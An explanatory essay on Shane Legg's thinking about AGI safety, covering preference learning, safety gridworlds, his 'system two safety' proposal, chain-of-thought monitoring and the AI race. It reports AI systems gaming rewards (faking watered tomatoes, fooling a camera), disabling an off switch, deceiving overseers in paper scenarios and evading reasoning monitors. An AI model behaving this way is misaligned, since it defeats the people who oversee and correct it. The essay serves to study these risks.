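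Abstract analysis has nevertheless done better than "very shaky" implies. Steve Omohundro, for example, explained why almost any machine would have reasons to protect itself without having a working AGI to study. Legg himself helped with this kind of work. *Reinforcement learning with a corrupted reward channel*, which he wrote with Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and Laurent Orseau, defines a class of situations in which the reward an agent sees may differ from the true reward, and proves that no agent can do well in all of them without further assumptions. It also shows that giving the agent other sources of information sometimes solves the problem. This is close to what the LessWrong reader wanted, since it applies to agents that nobody has built, but it identifies a danger without supplying a safe design.

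Ben Goertzel, Legg's former boss, took a position between the two sides. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post in 2008, he doubted that theory alone would produce a big breakthrough in AGI, but thought people who had studied the theory would be very well placed to guide what happened after one. In October 2010, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (Goertzel, 2010) set out the Institute's argument, as he understood it, that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very fast and probably end up as one of the vast majority of possible minds that wouldn't keep humans around. He said the reasoning made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

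### Safety research on working systems

Legg co-wrote several papers, published by DeepMind in 2017 and 2018, that put his view into practice. Much of today's safety work builds on them.

The most influential is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project with OpenAI. In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, so somebody has to write a formula for the reward. This is easy for a game with a score and very hard for "be helpful" or even "do a backflip". Christiano and colleagues let the system learn the formula from people in three steps, which ran at the same time:

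1. The agent tries things out, and the system picks pairs of short video clips of its behaviour, a second or two long.
2. A person says which clip in each pair is closer to what they want.
3. A second neural network learns to predict rewards that would explain these choices, and the agent trains on the predicted rewards.

If R(A) is the total predicted reward in clip A and R(B) is the total in clip B, the model's chance that the person prefers A is:

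P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. When the person's choice differs from the prediction, training adjusts the rewards.

With about 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did with a hand-written reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take a person about five hours, or $36 of work at the American minimum wage. People could therefore cheaply teach a machine a goal they could recognise but not define.

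OpenAI's announcement of the work also described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. A philosopher could have predicted that a machine trained on people's judgments would learn to fool them, but the experiment showed that this can happen by accident in a very simple system. Legg had expected people to learn such things from concrete designs.

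In 2018 Legg also co-wrote a follow-up, led by Borja Ibarz, in which agents started from human demonstrations and then learned from comparisons. They beat plain imitation in seven of nine Atari games. In some games the agents found ways to earn high predicted reward without playing well, because the reward model had learned only roughly what people wanted.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), on which Legg is the last of eight authors, took the opposite approach and made the systems as simple as possible. It introduced eight small grid worlds, each of which isolates one safety problem. In one, a button lets the agent disable its own off switch. In another, the agent earns reward for watered tomatoes but can also step on a square that makes every tomato look watered. The agent sees its reward but not a second score, which measures whether it behaved as its designers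 intended. This departs from the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that the reward is by definition what the designers want.

They tested two standard learning algorithms. Both learned to fake the watering, and one also learned to disable the off switch. The team called the worlds minimal safety checks because an algorithm that misbehaves in so simple a setting is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one. Passing doesn't show that an algorithm is safe, since one clever enough to know it is in a test might still be dangerous. *AI Safety Gridworlds* presents its problems as long-term ones that might not matter much until people build powerful general systems. The tests therefore also partly answer the LessWrong reader, since researchers were studying the faults of future machines on toy systems that could do no harm.

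In November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), with Legg as last author, turned the method into a plan for more capable systems. It separates learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. This relies on people finding results easier to judge than to produce, which is true of a backflip but doubtful for a computer chip design. When results are hard to judge, the paper proposes training assistants with the same method to help. One assistant might check how hot the chip runs and another how fast it is, and the person would combine their reports. The user could then train a more capable agent, which could help judge something harder still.

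Each step depends on the one before it, so an error in an early assistant could spread to everything after it. The paper lists this kind of problem among the open challenges and presents the approach as a research direction. The approach is much closer to Legg's position in 2008 than to Yudkowsky's, because it starts with imperfect systems and tries to keep them under control as they improve.

Researchers soon applied the 2017 method to language. OpenAI used it in 2020 to train models to summarise text and in 2022 to make them follow instructions, and ChatGPT came out of that work. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites all of this work and deals with disagreement between people about which behaviour is better, a problem the early experiments could mostly ignore. The gridworlds were less influential. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them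 first among safety benchmarks, followed by OpenAI's Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach a goal without crashing into things. Developers now also use far more realistic tasks to test language models for deception and resistance to shutdown.

### How the two arguments have fared

Legg was largely right that safety methods would come out of real systems. In 2008 nobody was planning to align an AI by having people compare its answers, because no AI gave answers worth comparing. But the method depends on people being able to judge the answers, so it provides little evidence about how to align a system that understands much more than they do, which is the case Yudkowsky was worried about.

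The record is less clear on whether theory would have taken too long. As Legg predicted, the Singularity Institute did not produce a safe design before others built powerful AI, but for much of that time it had hardly tried. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a speaker from the institute, by then called MIRI, says that for most of its history it had been busy with other work, such as strategic research, building a community and training people in rationality, which other groups had since taken over. MIRI's small staff then did more technical work for about a decade without getting near a practical theory. That makes Legg's forecast look right, though a field with thousands of researchers might have done better.

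MIRI's leaders have since changed course. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed chip tracking, inspections, limits on training and whether an agreement between the United States and China could provide more time. In effect, MIRI has accepted Legg's premise that safety takes longer to work out than AGI. But Legg wanted to make the first machine as safe as possible, while MIRI's leaders want governments to delay it if the theory can't be ready in time.

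Nobody has yet tested Yudkowsky's claim that safety is pass or fail. Today's systems are safe to varying degrees, since developers find faults, fix some and release a better version. He could reply that this works only while the systems are too weak to stop anyone from correcting them, and that nobody could correct a superintelligence after its first failure. Legg's experience at DeepMind can't refute this, because nobody there has had to control a machine cleverer than its makers.

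Legg's approach also has a drawback that he didn't mention in 2008 or 2011. If researchers have to build capable systems to learn how to make them safe, safety work helps bring AGI closer. Learning from human preferences, for example, made language models more obedient and less offensive, which also made them much easier to sell and drew in money for larger models. The method probably narrowed the gap between capability and safety at first and widened it later. A venture fund for AGI teams, which Legg suggested in 2009, could have had the same effect.

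Legg's 2023 proposal to have people check an AI's reasoning about ethics may be the clearest sign that he was right to wait for a concrete design. The proposal requires a machine that can reason in words, and nobody had one in 2008.

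## His proposal for aligning a very capable system

In October 2023, Patel asked Legg what it would take to align human-level and superhuman AI. Legg offered to describe Google DeepMind's existing work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and studying their inner workings, but Patel asked what he thought needed to be done. Legg replied with an idea that he said might be "slightly naive". Later in the conversation, he said that this was his own view and that people at the company held many different ones.

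Two months later he presented the idea again in a short talk, *System Two Safety* (2023). He suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI might be to do the obvious thing, and asked his listeners to tell him why that was a terrible idea. He gave more of his reasons in the interview, but stated his claims more precisely in the talk.

### The argument step by step

Legg's argument goes like this:

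1. Powerful AGI is coming, and trying to contain a very capable system probably won't work, so it has to be ethical from the start.
2. People who face a hard ethical decision shouldn't do the first thing that comes to mind. They should calm down, think of what they could do, work out what would follow from each option, and compare the results with their values.
3. A language model does "blurt out" the first thing, because it samples its answer from probabilities that it learned in training.
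4. Further training can improve these first reactions, but the improvement probably won't be robust.
5. The system therefore has to reason through its options step by step, using a good model of the world and a good understanding of people and ethics, and then take the most ethical option.
6. Society has to choose which ethics the system should follow.
7. People have to check the reasoning, both before and after release.

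The contrast between first reactions and deliberate thought comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called them System 1 and System 2. Legg's description of language models was fair in 2023 but is now out of date, because companies train their leading models to reason at length in writing before they answer. He was asking for something like this about a year before such models went on sale.

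In the fourth step, Legg was judging a method he had helped to invent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of making a chatbot helpful and polite, grew out of his 2017 work on human preferences. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has a model criticise answers against a written list of principles, so that AI judgments replace many of the human ones. Legg thought both were useful, but a model can meet an enormous variety of situations, and training covers only some of them. He compared this kind of training to training yourself out of a bad habit.

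For example, if situations differ in just 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is angry or the request is in French, there are 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A million training examples would cover fewer than one in a thousand of them. This exaggerates the problem, because a model that learns good behaviour in one situation usually carries some of it over to others. But nobody can be sure how much, and people still find ways to talk chatbots into things their makers trained them to refuse.

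### Three necessary properties

In the talk, Legg said a safe AGI should be at least as ethical, and as well aligned with human values, as a competent and highly ethical person. He agreed that people should aim higher, but said such a person wouldn't turn the world into paperclips, the standard example of a machine causing a catastrophe by pursuing a trivial goal to an extreme.

He then asked which properties such a system must have:

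- a model of the world at least as good as a person's, including an understanding of people and their ethics
- reasoning that is at least as good as a person's, and robust
- a clear specification of the values and ethics that its makers want it to follow

A powerful agent that misjudges the world or reasons badly will make mistakes that no competent person would make. An agent without a specification would follow values that nobody had chosen. Legg concluded that every AGI safety plan has to solve these problems, and that safety is inseparable from capability. He thought that models might well reach human level in world modeling and reasoning within a few years. He didn't think the specification would be too hard either, if people wanted fairly normal human values. A model trained on human writing already represents those values, so its makers only have to point to them.

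The properties seem necessary, but they aren't enough to make a system safe. An embezzler may know his company well, reason carefully and have read the code of conduct, yet have no intention of following it. Legg's answer was to build a loop around the model that makes it consult the specification before every action. The loop also has to make the model intend to follow the specification, and Legg said very little in the talk about how it would do that.

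The standard is also a little low for the machine he had in mind. A competent, ethical person is safe partly because one person can't do much harm and other people can object. Legg wrote in his thesis that power amplifies intention, so a small moral blind spot could do far more damage in a superintelligence than in a doctor or a judge.

### One decision worked through

Legg told Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that lying is usually wrong, but that it may be the ethical choice if bad people are looking for somebody and a lie would save that person's life. In a version of this example with invented details, an AI system answers the phone at a refuge for people escaping violence, and a man asks whether his sister is staying there. She is, and she has told the staff that he is dangerous.

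A system that gave its first reaction might tell him, because its training rewarded helpful and honest answers. Under Legg's proposal, it would start by listing its options and predicting the outcome of each.

| Option | Likely result | Ethical judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Tell him she is there | He may come and attack her | Honest, but far too dangerous |
| Refuse to say | He learns nothing if the refuge refuses everyone, but may guess the truth if it doesn't | Best if it protects her, since nobody has to lie |
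| Tell him she isn't there | He probably looks elsewhere | A lie, but justified if a refusal would give her away |

Whether the system should refuse to answer or lie depends on how the refuge's staff normally respond to callers. If they give every caller the same refusal, the system can protect her without lying. If they normally tell callers when someone isn't there, a refusal effectively confirms that she is. An ethical system with a poor model of the world could easily miss this difference, so Legg had good reason to treat capability as part of safety.

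Afterwards the staff would read the system's written reasoning to check that it had noticed the danger, considered refusing, and applied the principles they gave it. If it had protected the woman only because it mistook the man for a salesman, its reasoning would still need fixing despite the good outcome.

The reasoning also has to be extremely reliable. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that it gets 1,000 calls like this one all right is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The staff might make more mistakes than that. Legg's test in the interview was whether the system followed its principles at least as well as a group of human experts, and a system could pass that test and still make a fatal mistake.

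### Patel's objections

Patel began with the main worry of people who fear misaligned AI, which is that a powerful AI will understand the effects of its actions but won't care about the ones that matter to people. Better System 2 thinking would then only make it better at planning for its own ends.

Legg replied that the system also needs a really good understanding of ethics, and that people need to tell it which values to follow. This reply doesn't answer the objection, because the embezzler can understand ethics too. It helps only with a milder problem, in which the machine has good aims but misunderstands what people want. That problem looked serious in 2008, when no machine had any grasp of human values, but it looks much less serious now.

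Patel then asked how anyone could be confident that a superhuman model would keep the right values, or would have learned them at all. Legg answered the first question by saying that a system that bases all its decisions on good values shouldn't do anything to undermine them, because that would be inconsistent.

Legg's best reply is that an agent that cares about honesty has a reason to refuse a change that would make it dishonest. Steve Omohundro used the same reasoning in 2008 to argue that machines would protect their goals. But the reasoning applies equally to bad values, so Legg's reply succeeds only if the values are right at the start. A machine whose values start out slightly wrong has a reason to stop people from correcting them. The reply also covers only changes the agent chooses, and further training or long experience could change its values in other ways.

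Patel asked how they would get there. "Yeah, that's the challenge", Legg said, adding that a profoundly ethical system has to be very capable. Patel replied that world models and reasoning would improve anyway as models advanced, so the difficulty must lie in the ethics. Legg agreed that the capabilities would improve anyway and called this a nice property. For the ethics, he suggested training the system on lectures, papers and books until it understood the subject at least as well as a very good ethicist. People would then decide which ethics it should apply, and engineers would build it to analyze the ethics of every decision it made.

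Patel objected that a model that has read everything has also read Mao, so it understands Maoist ethics too, and he asked how anyone could make sure it followed the ethics people had picked. Legg said people would have to specify the principles. When Patel asked how they would make sure it obeyed the specification, Legg said they would have to check it as it went along. Checking can usefully show that the system hasn't adopted the values, but it doesn't instil them. Legg had already acknowledged this difficulty, calling it the challenge.

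Patel's last objection was that developers who reward a system whenever it seems to follow the rules may be training it to deceive them. Legg agreed that reinforcement has some dangerous aspects. He thought it more robust to check the system's reasoning process, grill it for some time about its understanding of ethics, and have people constantly review its decisions after release.

This is a partial success. In the refuge example, the reasoning shows whether the system protected the woman on purpose or by luck, which the answer alone doesn't. But the danger comes back if developers use the checks for training. If they mark a system down whenever its reasoning mentions a wish to please its examiners, it may learn to leave this out while behaving the same way. If they never train on the checks, the reasoning stays more honest, but they have to correct the fault in some other way. Legg didn't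 discuss this choice, and it has become one of the central problems for his approach.

Later in the interview, Patel asked which line of safety research made Legg most optimistic. Legg didn't want to pick favourites but mentioned Deliberative Dialogue, a project Geoffrey Irving led at Google DeepMind. AI systems debate what an agent should do or which answer is correct, and people judge the debate with the help of AI. Legg thought this could help alignment keep up with increasingly powerful systems. It would also help with a weakness in his own proposal, because a person who can't follow a clever argument may still follow a dispute about one step of it.

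### What readers on LessWrong made of it

LessWrong readers disagreed about whether this was an alignment proposal. The person who started the discussion was delighted with it and thought it more concrete than anything from OpenAI or Anthropic. This reader had already proposed something similar for agents built on language models. There, a program asks the model for a plan, then asks it to check the plan against a set of principles, perhaps using a different model or a fresh start for each step. People also review the decisions.

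On the sympathetic reading, Legg's proposal has a mechanism, because the program can refuse to carry out any plan that fails the review, even if the model would have preferred it. A weakness is that the reviewer may share the planner's faults. The reader admitted that they might have read too much of this design into Legg's words, and had not learned clearly from him how to ensure that a system acts on its understanding of ethics.

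The harshest critic said that Legg's answer to the alignment problem, a better world model and an ability to reflect, would only make a system more capable. The critic thought Legg either didn't know what the problem was or was trying to give that impression. Others found this unfair to somebody who had been thinking about the subject for so long. One of them agreed that Legg had kept returning to capabilities, even when Patel asked directly about getting models to want to follow the principles, and guessed that Legg didn't think the question especially important.

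The charge fairly describes most of what Legg said. He himself called the better reasoning "a capabilities thing to some extent", and said in his talk that the two were intertwined. The guess about his priorities is plausible but hard to confirm from ten minutes of conversation. The charge also leaves out the checking, which would have to catch a system with the wrong values and is the only part of his proposal that doesn't improve automatically as models do.

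Another reader worried that Legg wanted to make models more consequentialist, meaning that they would judge actions by their outcomes. Optimists about language models like that these models don't pursue outcomes single-mindedly and usually accept correction. Someone replied that a system could deliberate about whether it was breaking a rule, rather than about outcomes. In the refuge, for example, a system could check each answer against a rule never to reveal who is staying there, without predicting anything. This is a good defence of deliberation in general, but it doesn't fit Legg's example two years later, in which the system breaks a rule because of the consequences of keeping it.

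One reader thought Legg was describing a training method that treats the system as a black box, while another took the same passage to reject training in favour of a review that people could inspect. The second interpretation is more likely because Legg repeatedly calls for people to check the reasoning, but he described the crucial step too vaguely to rule out the first.

### The idea in 2025

By the time Legg talked to Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast, models that reason in writing were in everyday use. He said that some people call the approach chain-of-thought monitoring, after the name for a model's written reasoning, while he calls it system two safety. In 2023 his standard had been a competent, ethical person, but he now thought that a system with very tight reasoning and a strong grasp of the right ethics should in principle become more ethical than people, because it could apply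 its principles more consistently. He hoped that its ethics might improve along with its intelligence, which would make the approach suitable for superintelligence.

Fry asked whether a machine that doesn't live in the world as people do could be grounded in human ethics. Legg answered that there is no single human ethics, and that a system would have to understand how norms differ between places. He added that models get some grounding from the human writing they learn from, and would get more as they acted in the world and learned from experience.

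Legg also said, as he hadn't to Patel, that developers have to check that the written reasoning accurately reflects what the system is trying to do, and that ways to look inside the system could give them extra reassurance. Intentions mattered to him because people might accept that a system caused some harm while doing its best in a tricky situation, but not that it caused the harm on purpose. This comes much closer to Patel's original worry than anything Legg said in 2023, and he recognised that reading the reasoning isn't enough.

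The example of the justified lie raises a problem that Fry didn't mention, though. A system that will deceive people when it judges that to be right may one day judge it right to deceive the people who check it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that helps to plan a city. It persuades the planners to adopt its design, fabricates polls in its favour and hides complaints, believing that people would agree with it if they knew better. Such a system would have gone through all of Legg's steps and would consider its own reasoning ethical.

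Legg is one of the authors, though not one of the 23 listed as core contributors. The paper covers AI systems up to about the level of the most skilled 1% of adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on safety methods that developers could add quickly to today's systems. They pass over some approaches that might offer firmer theoretical guarantees because these might not be ready in time. Legg had made almost the same argument against Yudkowsky in 2008.

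Under the plan, developers first try to train a model that pursues the goals they intend. In case this fails, they also treat it as a company would treat an employee it doesn't trust, limiting its access, logging its actions and monitoring it for suspicious behaviour. Legg had told Patel that containment probably wouldn't work, but he was talking about systems that would eventually become very capable. The paper covers an earlier stage, where these restrictions may still hold.

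Shah and colleagues write that people could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system knew when it produced an answer and always judged correctly whether to endorse it. The system's written reasoning helps people learn what it knew, as long as that reasoning is complete. To improve people's judgment, Shah and colleagues suggest having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, similar to the debates Legg liked in 2023.

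The paper also goes further than Legg did on Patel's question about deception. Its greatest concern is deceptive alignment, in which a system has a long-term goal that differs from what people want, knows this, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. The paper gives the example of a programming assistant that earns rewards when the company uses its code. The assistant learns to aim for getting its code accepted, and takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it with more access, it slips in a flaw that lets it release code without review.

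This requires three things. The training has to reward something other than what the developers want, which is very common. The model has to be able to plan ahead, which is very likely as models improve. It also has to turn the unintended goal into a long-term one, and estimates of how likely that is range from very unlikely to plausible, because nobody had yet seen it happen. Shah and colleagues also leave open how hard alignment is overall. Methods like human feedback might be largely sufficient, or overseeing a superhuman system might be impossible. They recommend cautious assumptions, which are more pessimistic than the tone of Legg's talk.

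They list readable reasoning among design choices that help but aren't enough on their own. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, and a future model might hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

### Whether people can trust the written reasoning

In July 2025 Legg co-authored a paper on this problem. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning gives people an unusual chance to see what an AI system intends. The 41 authors come from rival companies, universities and research groups, and they state in a note that they speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers. They make Legg's checks more precise by giving two reasons why a model might write out its real reasoning.

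One reason is that models need to write down some of their reasoning. In a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, information passes up through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. Only the text already written can carry results from the upper layers back to the lower ones. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can handle therefore has to use the text for intermediate results, much as a person needs paper for a long sum. If a dangerous plan takes that much reasoning, some of it should appear in the text.

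The other reason is habit. Models learn from human writing, so they tend to use words in the ordinary way and often think out loud when they don't need to. Monitors have caught models writing things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. But Korbak and colleagues don't regard this as robust, because a habit can change. They also accept that even on a hard task a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

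They also list ways developers could lose this view of a model's reasoning. Much more training that rewards only correct results could make the writing drift from readable English. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could make it less faithful, though Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that some training on the reasoning would make models safer. New architectures could let models think at length without words. The researchers conclude that developers should measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results, and use monitoring only to supplement other safety methods.

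Extra methods help most when they fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same ones. For example, a person and an AI system reading the same reasoning would both miss anything it leaves out.

Measuring the problem is also hard. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a method that needs few resources. Another language model scores the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps that lead to the answer). Good scores would rule out gibberish and large gaps, but a deceptive explanation could also score well on both, so the scores can't prove that the reasoning is sincere.

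The evidence from 2026 is discouraging. In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its safety document for the model, as quoted by Gizmodo, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra is much better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and sometimes writes less when testers tell it they are monitoring it. In some simulated attacks it succeeded without writing any reasoning.

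OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than the previous model to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That fits the argument from necessity, and suggests that monitoring still works when a plan is hard enough that the model has to write it down.

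This offers little reassurance about Legg's proposal, though. Many ethical decisions, such as whether to mislead a caller, take little reasoning for a powerful model. The model could make them without writing out its reasoning, then write an ethical explanation for the people who check. As models learn to do more reasoning without writing it out, they will be able to do this with more decisions.

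The trend may well continue. Astra uses what Fortune (2026) calls looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning between words. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Both were Legg's co-authors on the 2025 paper. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that a later model is even better at evading monitoring in some tests. He expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter, but thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some sabotage for now.

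None of this concerns a Google model, and developers could still choose designs that keep the reasoning readable. But that would probably reduce performance somewhat, and developers are competing with one another. Legg was right in 2025 to say that people must check whether the reasoning is accurate. OpenAI is looking into methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly, the kind of extra reassurance he had in mind. Shah and colleagues said research on models' inner workings was still far from reliable enough for such a check.

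### Easier, or only more definite

The podcast The Cognitive Revolution replayed the Patel interview in *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*. Its host said he hoped Legg was right that alignment gets easier in important ways as models become more sophisticated. It is less clear whether Legg had always thought so. His chicken-and-egg answer to Alexander Kruel in 2011 was about timing, and he didn't say how hard the problem would be.

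In a 2008 argument with Yudkowsky, Legg expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. His 2023 estimates reversed that order, with a 70% chance of solving alignment by 2028 and a 50% chance of AGI by then.

Part of the change comes from a lower standard for success. In 2008 he was talking about an extremely robust solution that people would find before they built anything powerful. In 2023 he had in mind a system as ethical as a good person, with people watching over it. Someone with Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence would say that meeting this standard doesn't solve the problem.

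But Legg does seem to have become more optimistic about the problem itself, for a good reason. Nobody in 2008 or 2011 knew how to get human values into a machine in any form. Language models now learn a great deal about those values from ordinary text, so he could reasonably say in 2023 that specifying them wasn't too hard. He was much less definite about making a system act on the values it understands. He told Patel that this was the challenge, and two years later told Fry that it was still unsolved.

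## Building the technology he ranked as the greatest risk

Seven months after he co-founded DeepMind to build AI, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. He seems never to have explained fully in public why he thought building it was sensible. He came closest in *Funding safe AGI*, a blog post from August 2009, fifteen months before DeepMind was founded.

### The plan of August 2009

The post was about the Singularity Institute. Legg wrote that, from the outside, the Institute seemed to regard AGI as so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct system, had any hope of producing something safe. He called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail. He thought it would be better for a parent organisation to back several promising teams, drop the ones that made no progress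 and pick up new ones, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

The argument needs six premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whatever the people worried about safety do.
2. One tightly constrained project has almost no chance of getting there first.
3. An organisation that backs many teams and keeps replacing the weakest has a much better chance.
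4. Safety work stays general until there is a design to work on.
5. The organisation will recognise serious progress while there is still time to make the design safe.
6. The team will let it.

Legg asserted the second and third claims in the post. He had defended the first and fourth the year before, in his dispute with Yudkowsky. He didn't discuss the last two.

Invented numbers can illustrate the third premise. If each team has a 2% chance of building AGI and the teams succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The real gain would be smaller, because teams that share the same ideas tend to fail together. But without the first premise, the same arithmetic is an argument against the plan. If nobody else were going to build AGI, the fund would make a dangerous machine about seventeen times as likely, and the Institute's failure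 would hurt nobody.

One LessWrong reader said the plan sounded like the justification for gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The comparison is fair, because defenders of that research also argue that the danger will arise anyway, from nature or from someone less careful, and the researchers also depend on containing what they make.

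The fifth premise is the weakest. Suppose a system's ability doubles every six months. A funder who notices serious progress at a sixteenth of the dangerous level has two years to make the design safe, but one who notices at half that level has only six months. Legg didn't say what would count as serious progress. The team is best placed to judge, but it has reasons to exaggerate its progress to keep its funding and to play it down to keep the safety staff away.

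Legg had also predicted in 2008 that safety would take longer to solve than AGI. If he was right, even an early warning wouldn't leave enough time, so most of the safety work would have to be done in the background before any warning came. He may have accepted that time would run short, since he promised only a design "as safe as possible".

In September 2023, Legg told TIME that Google DeepMind was using the same kinds of alignment technique as everybody else on Gemini, its largest model yet, and might need "some more interesting" ones a generation or two later. Gemini 2 came out in December 2024, and the safety paper he co-wrote with Rohin Shah and others followed in April 2025, so the company roughly kept to this schedule, at least in its published research. But product generations are a poor guide to danger, because nobody knows in advance how much more capable the next one will be.

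The sixth premise also had problems. DeepMind was a single company, not a fund that could drop one team and back another. It did grow into something like a portfolio, with hundreds of researchers on many projects, but Legg told Patel that work such as AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, was probably not on the path to AGI. From 2014 it also had a parent organisation, but that was Google, which had other reasons for owning it. DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years for more independence, and the talks ended in 2021 without it. One LessWrong commenter, who thought even more highly of Legg than of Hassabis, didn't have the impression that Legg was in charge, which seems right. If Legg decided it was time to turn, he would still have to persuade the people who run the company.

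### Money, awareness and the race

In 2011 Legg told Kruel that reducing the risks needed much more money, but that extra money might make things worse. He didn't say how, but perhaps the money would go to people who were mainly building AGI and did a little safety work on the side, which is a fair objection to his own 2009 plan. He thought the larger obstacle was cultural, because few people took the subject seriously.

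DeepMind's early hiring supports him on this. Legg told Patel that it was always hard to find people to work on AGI safety. Around 2013, when DeepMind had money and a founder who cared about the problem, it made its first safety hire, a researcher who had already published on the subject. Even he would only work on safety part-time, because he thought that giving up all his work on making systems more capable could damage his career.

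Legg had also warned Kruel that wider awareness of the risks could be a "double edged sword", because companies or governments that panicked in secret might start an arms race.

Some people close to the subject soon had a similar fear. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a forum post from around 2012, starts from a $15 million investment in Vicarious, an AI start-up. The post imagines that this sets off $450 million of similar projects over ten years, with a third of the money paying for about 1,500 person-years of basic research on capabilities, and describes this as one of the worst cases. According to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related work in 2026 alone, about 450 times the post's ten-year total.

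A race did follow, and these are some of its main dates:

- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- May 2015: Sam Altman writes privately to Elon Musk that if people are going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announce OpenAI that December.
- 2021: Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
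- April 2023: Google merges its two AI laboratories.
- June 2026: Hassabis, at an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), speaks of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worries about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories.

Legg was right that there would be a race involving large companies, and partly right about its cause. Altman's message is very close to what Legg described, a private reaction to the thought of a powerful technology in the wrong hands. But the race became much faster after ChatGPT, when companies saw a product that millions of people wanted, and most of them were chasing the market rather than panicking about extinction. The race was not secret either, and companies now boast to investors about their spending. When Google moved Hassabis from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chair, it wrote in *The next chapter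 of our AI momentum* that "We have to accelerate all this work". His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero".

An open race is somewhat less dangerous than the one Legg feared, because governments and the public can see it and object. But as he expected, none of the companies wants to slow down alone.

### What DeepMind did to the race

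In 2023, Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities. Patel said that Legg had written blog posts "when you started DeepMind, back in 2008", with the aim of accelerating safety. Legg didn't correct the date, which is wrong. He wrote *Funding safe AGI* in August 2009 and co-founded DeepMind in November 2010. Patel's account of the motive is also generous, since the 2009 plan was to fund AGI teams and leave safety in the background until one of them made progress.

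Legg replied that he didn't know and that it was hard to judge. On safety, he said that DeepMind was the first AGI company, had always had a safety group and had published safety papers for many years. He thought this had given the field some credibility when AGI was still a fringe term. That is plausible, because a researcher who feared for his career in 2013 would have had much less to fear after a famous laboratory had published such work for several years. His claim that DeepMind had always had a safety group is harder to accept. If the first safety hire came around 2013, then in the company's first two or three years the group can hardly have been more than Legg and whichever colleagues had time.

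Legg said "I think we have accelerated capabilities", but added that it was difficult to know what would have happened otherwise. He pointed out that DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind a 2012 contest that drew a lot of investment into neural networks. He agreed that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, changed some people's minds, and that for some years the company could take on bigger projects than most academic groups. But he said the field was far larger than one company, and perhaps DeepMind had sped things up "a bit". He added that different researchers often have the same good ideas at around the same time, and that those about to publish often find that somebody else has nearly the same result.

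Patel said critics argue that people went into this business to speed up safety, but that the net effect may have been to speed up capabilities far more. He said they make the same point about OpenAI and Anthropic. The history above shows how this could happen. Founders who are worried about AGI raise money to build it carefully. Their success convinces investors that AGI is possible, and convinces other worried people that they can't leave it to the first group, so those people found their own company for the same reason. Each founder who acts on Legg's premise that somebody will build AGI anyway makes that premise more likely to be true.

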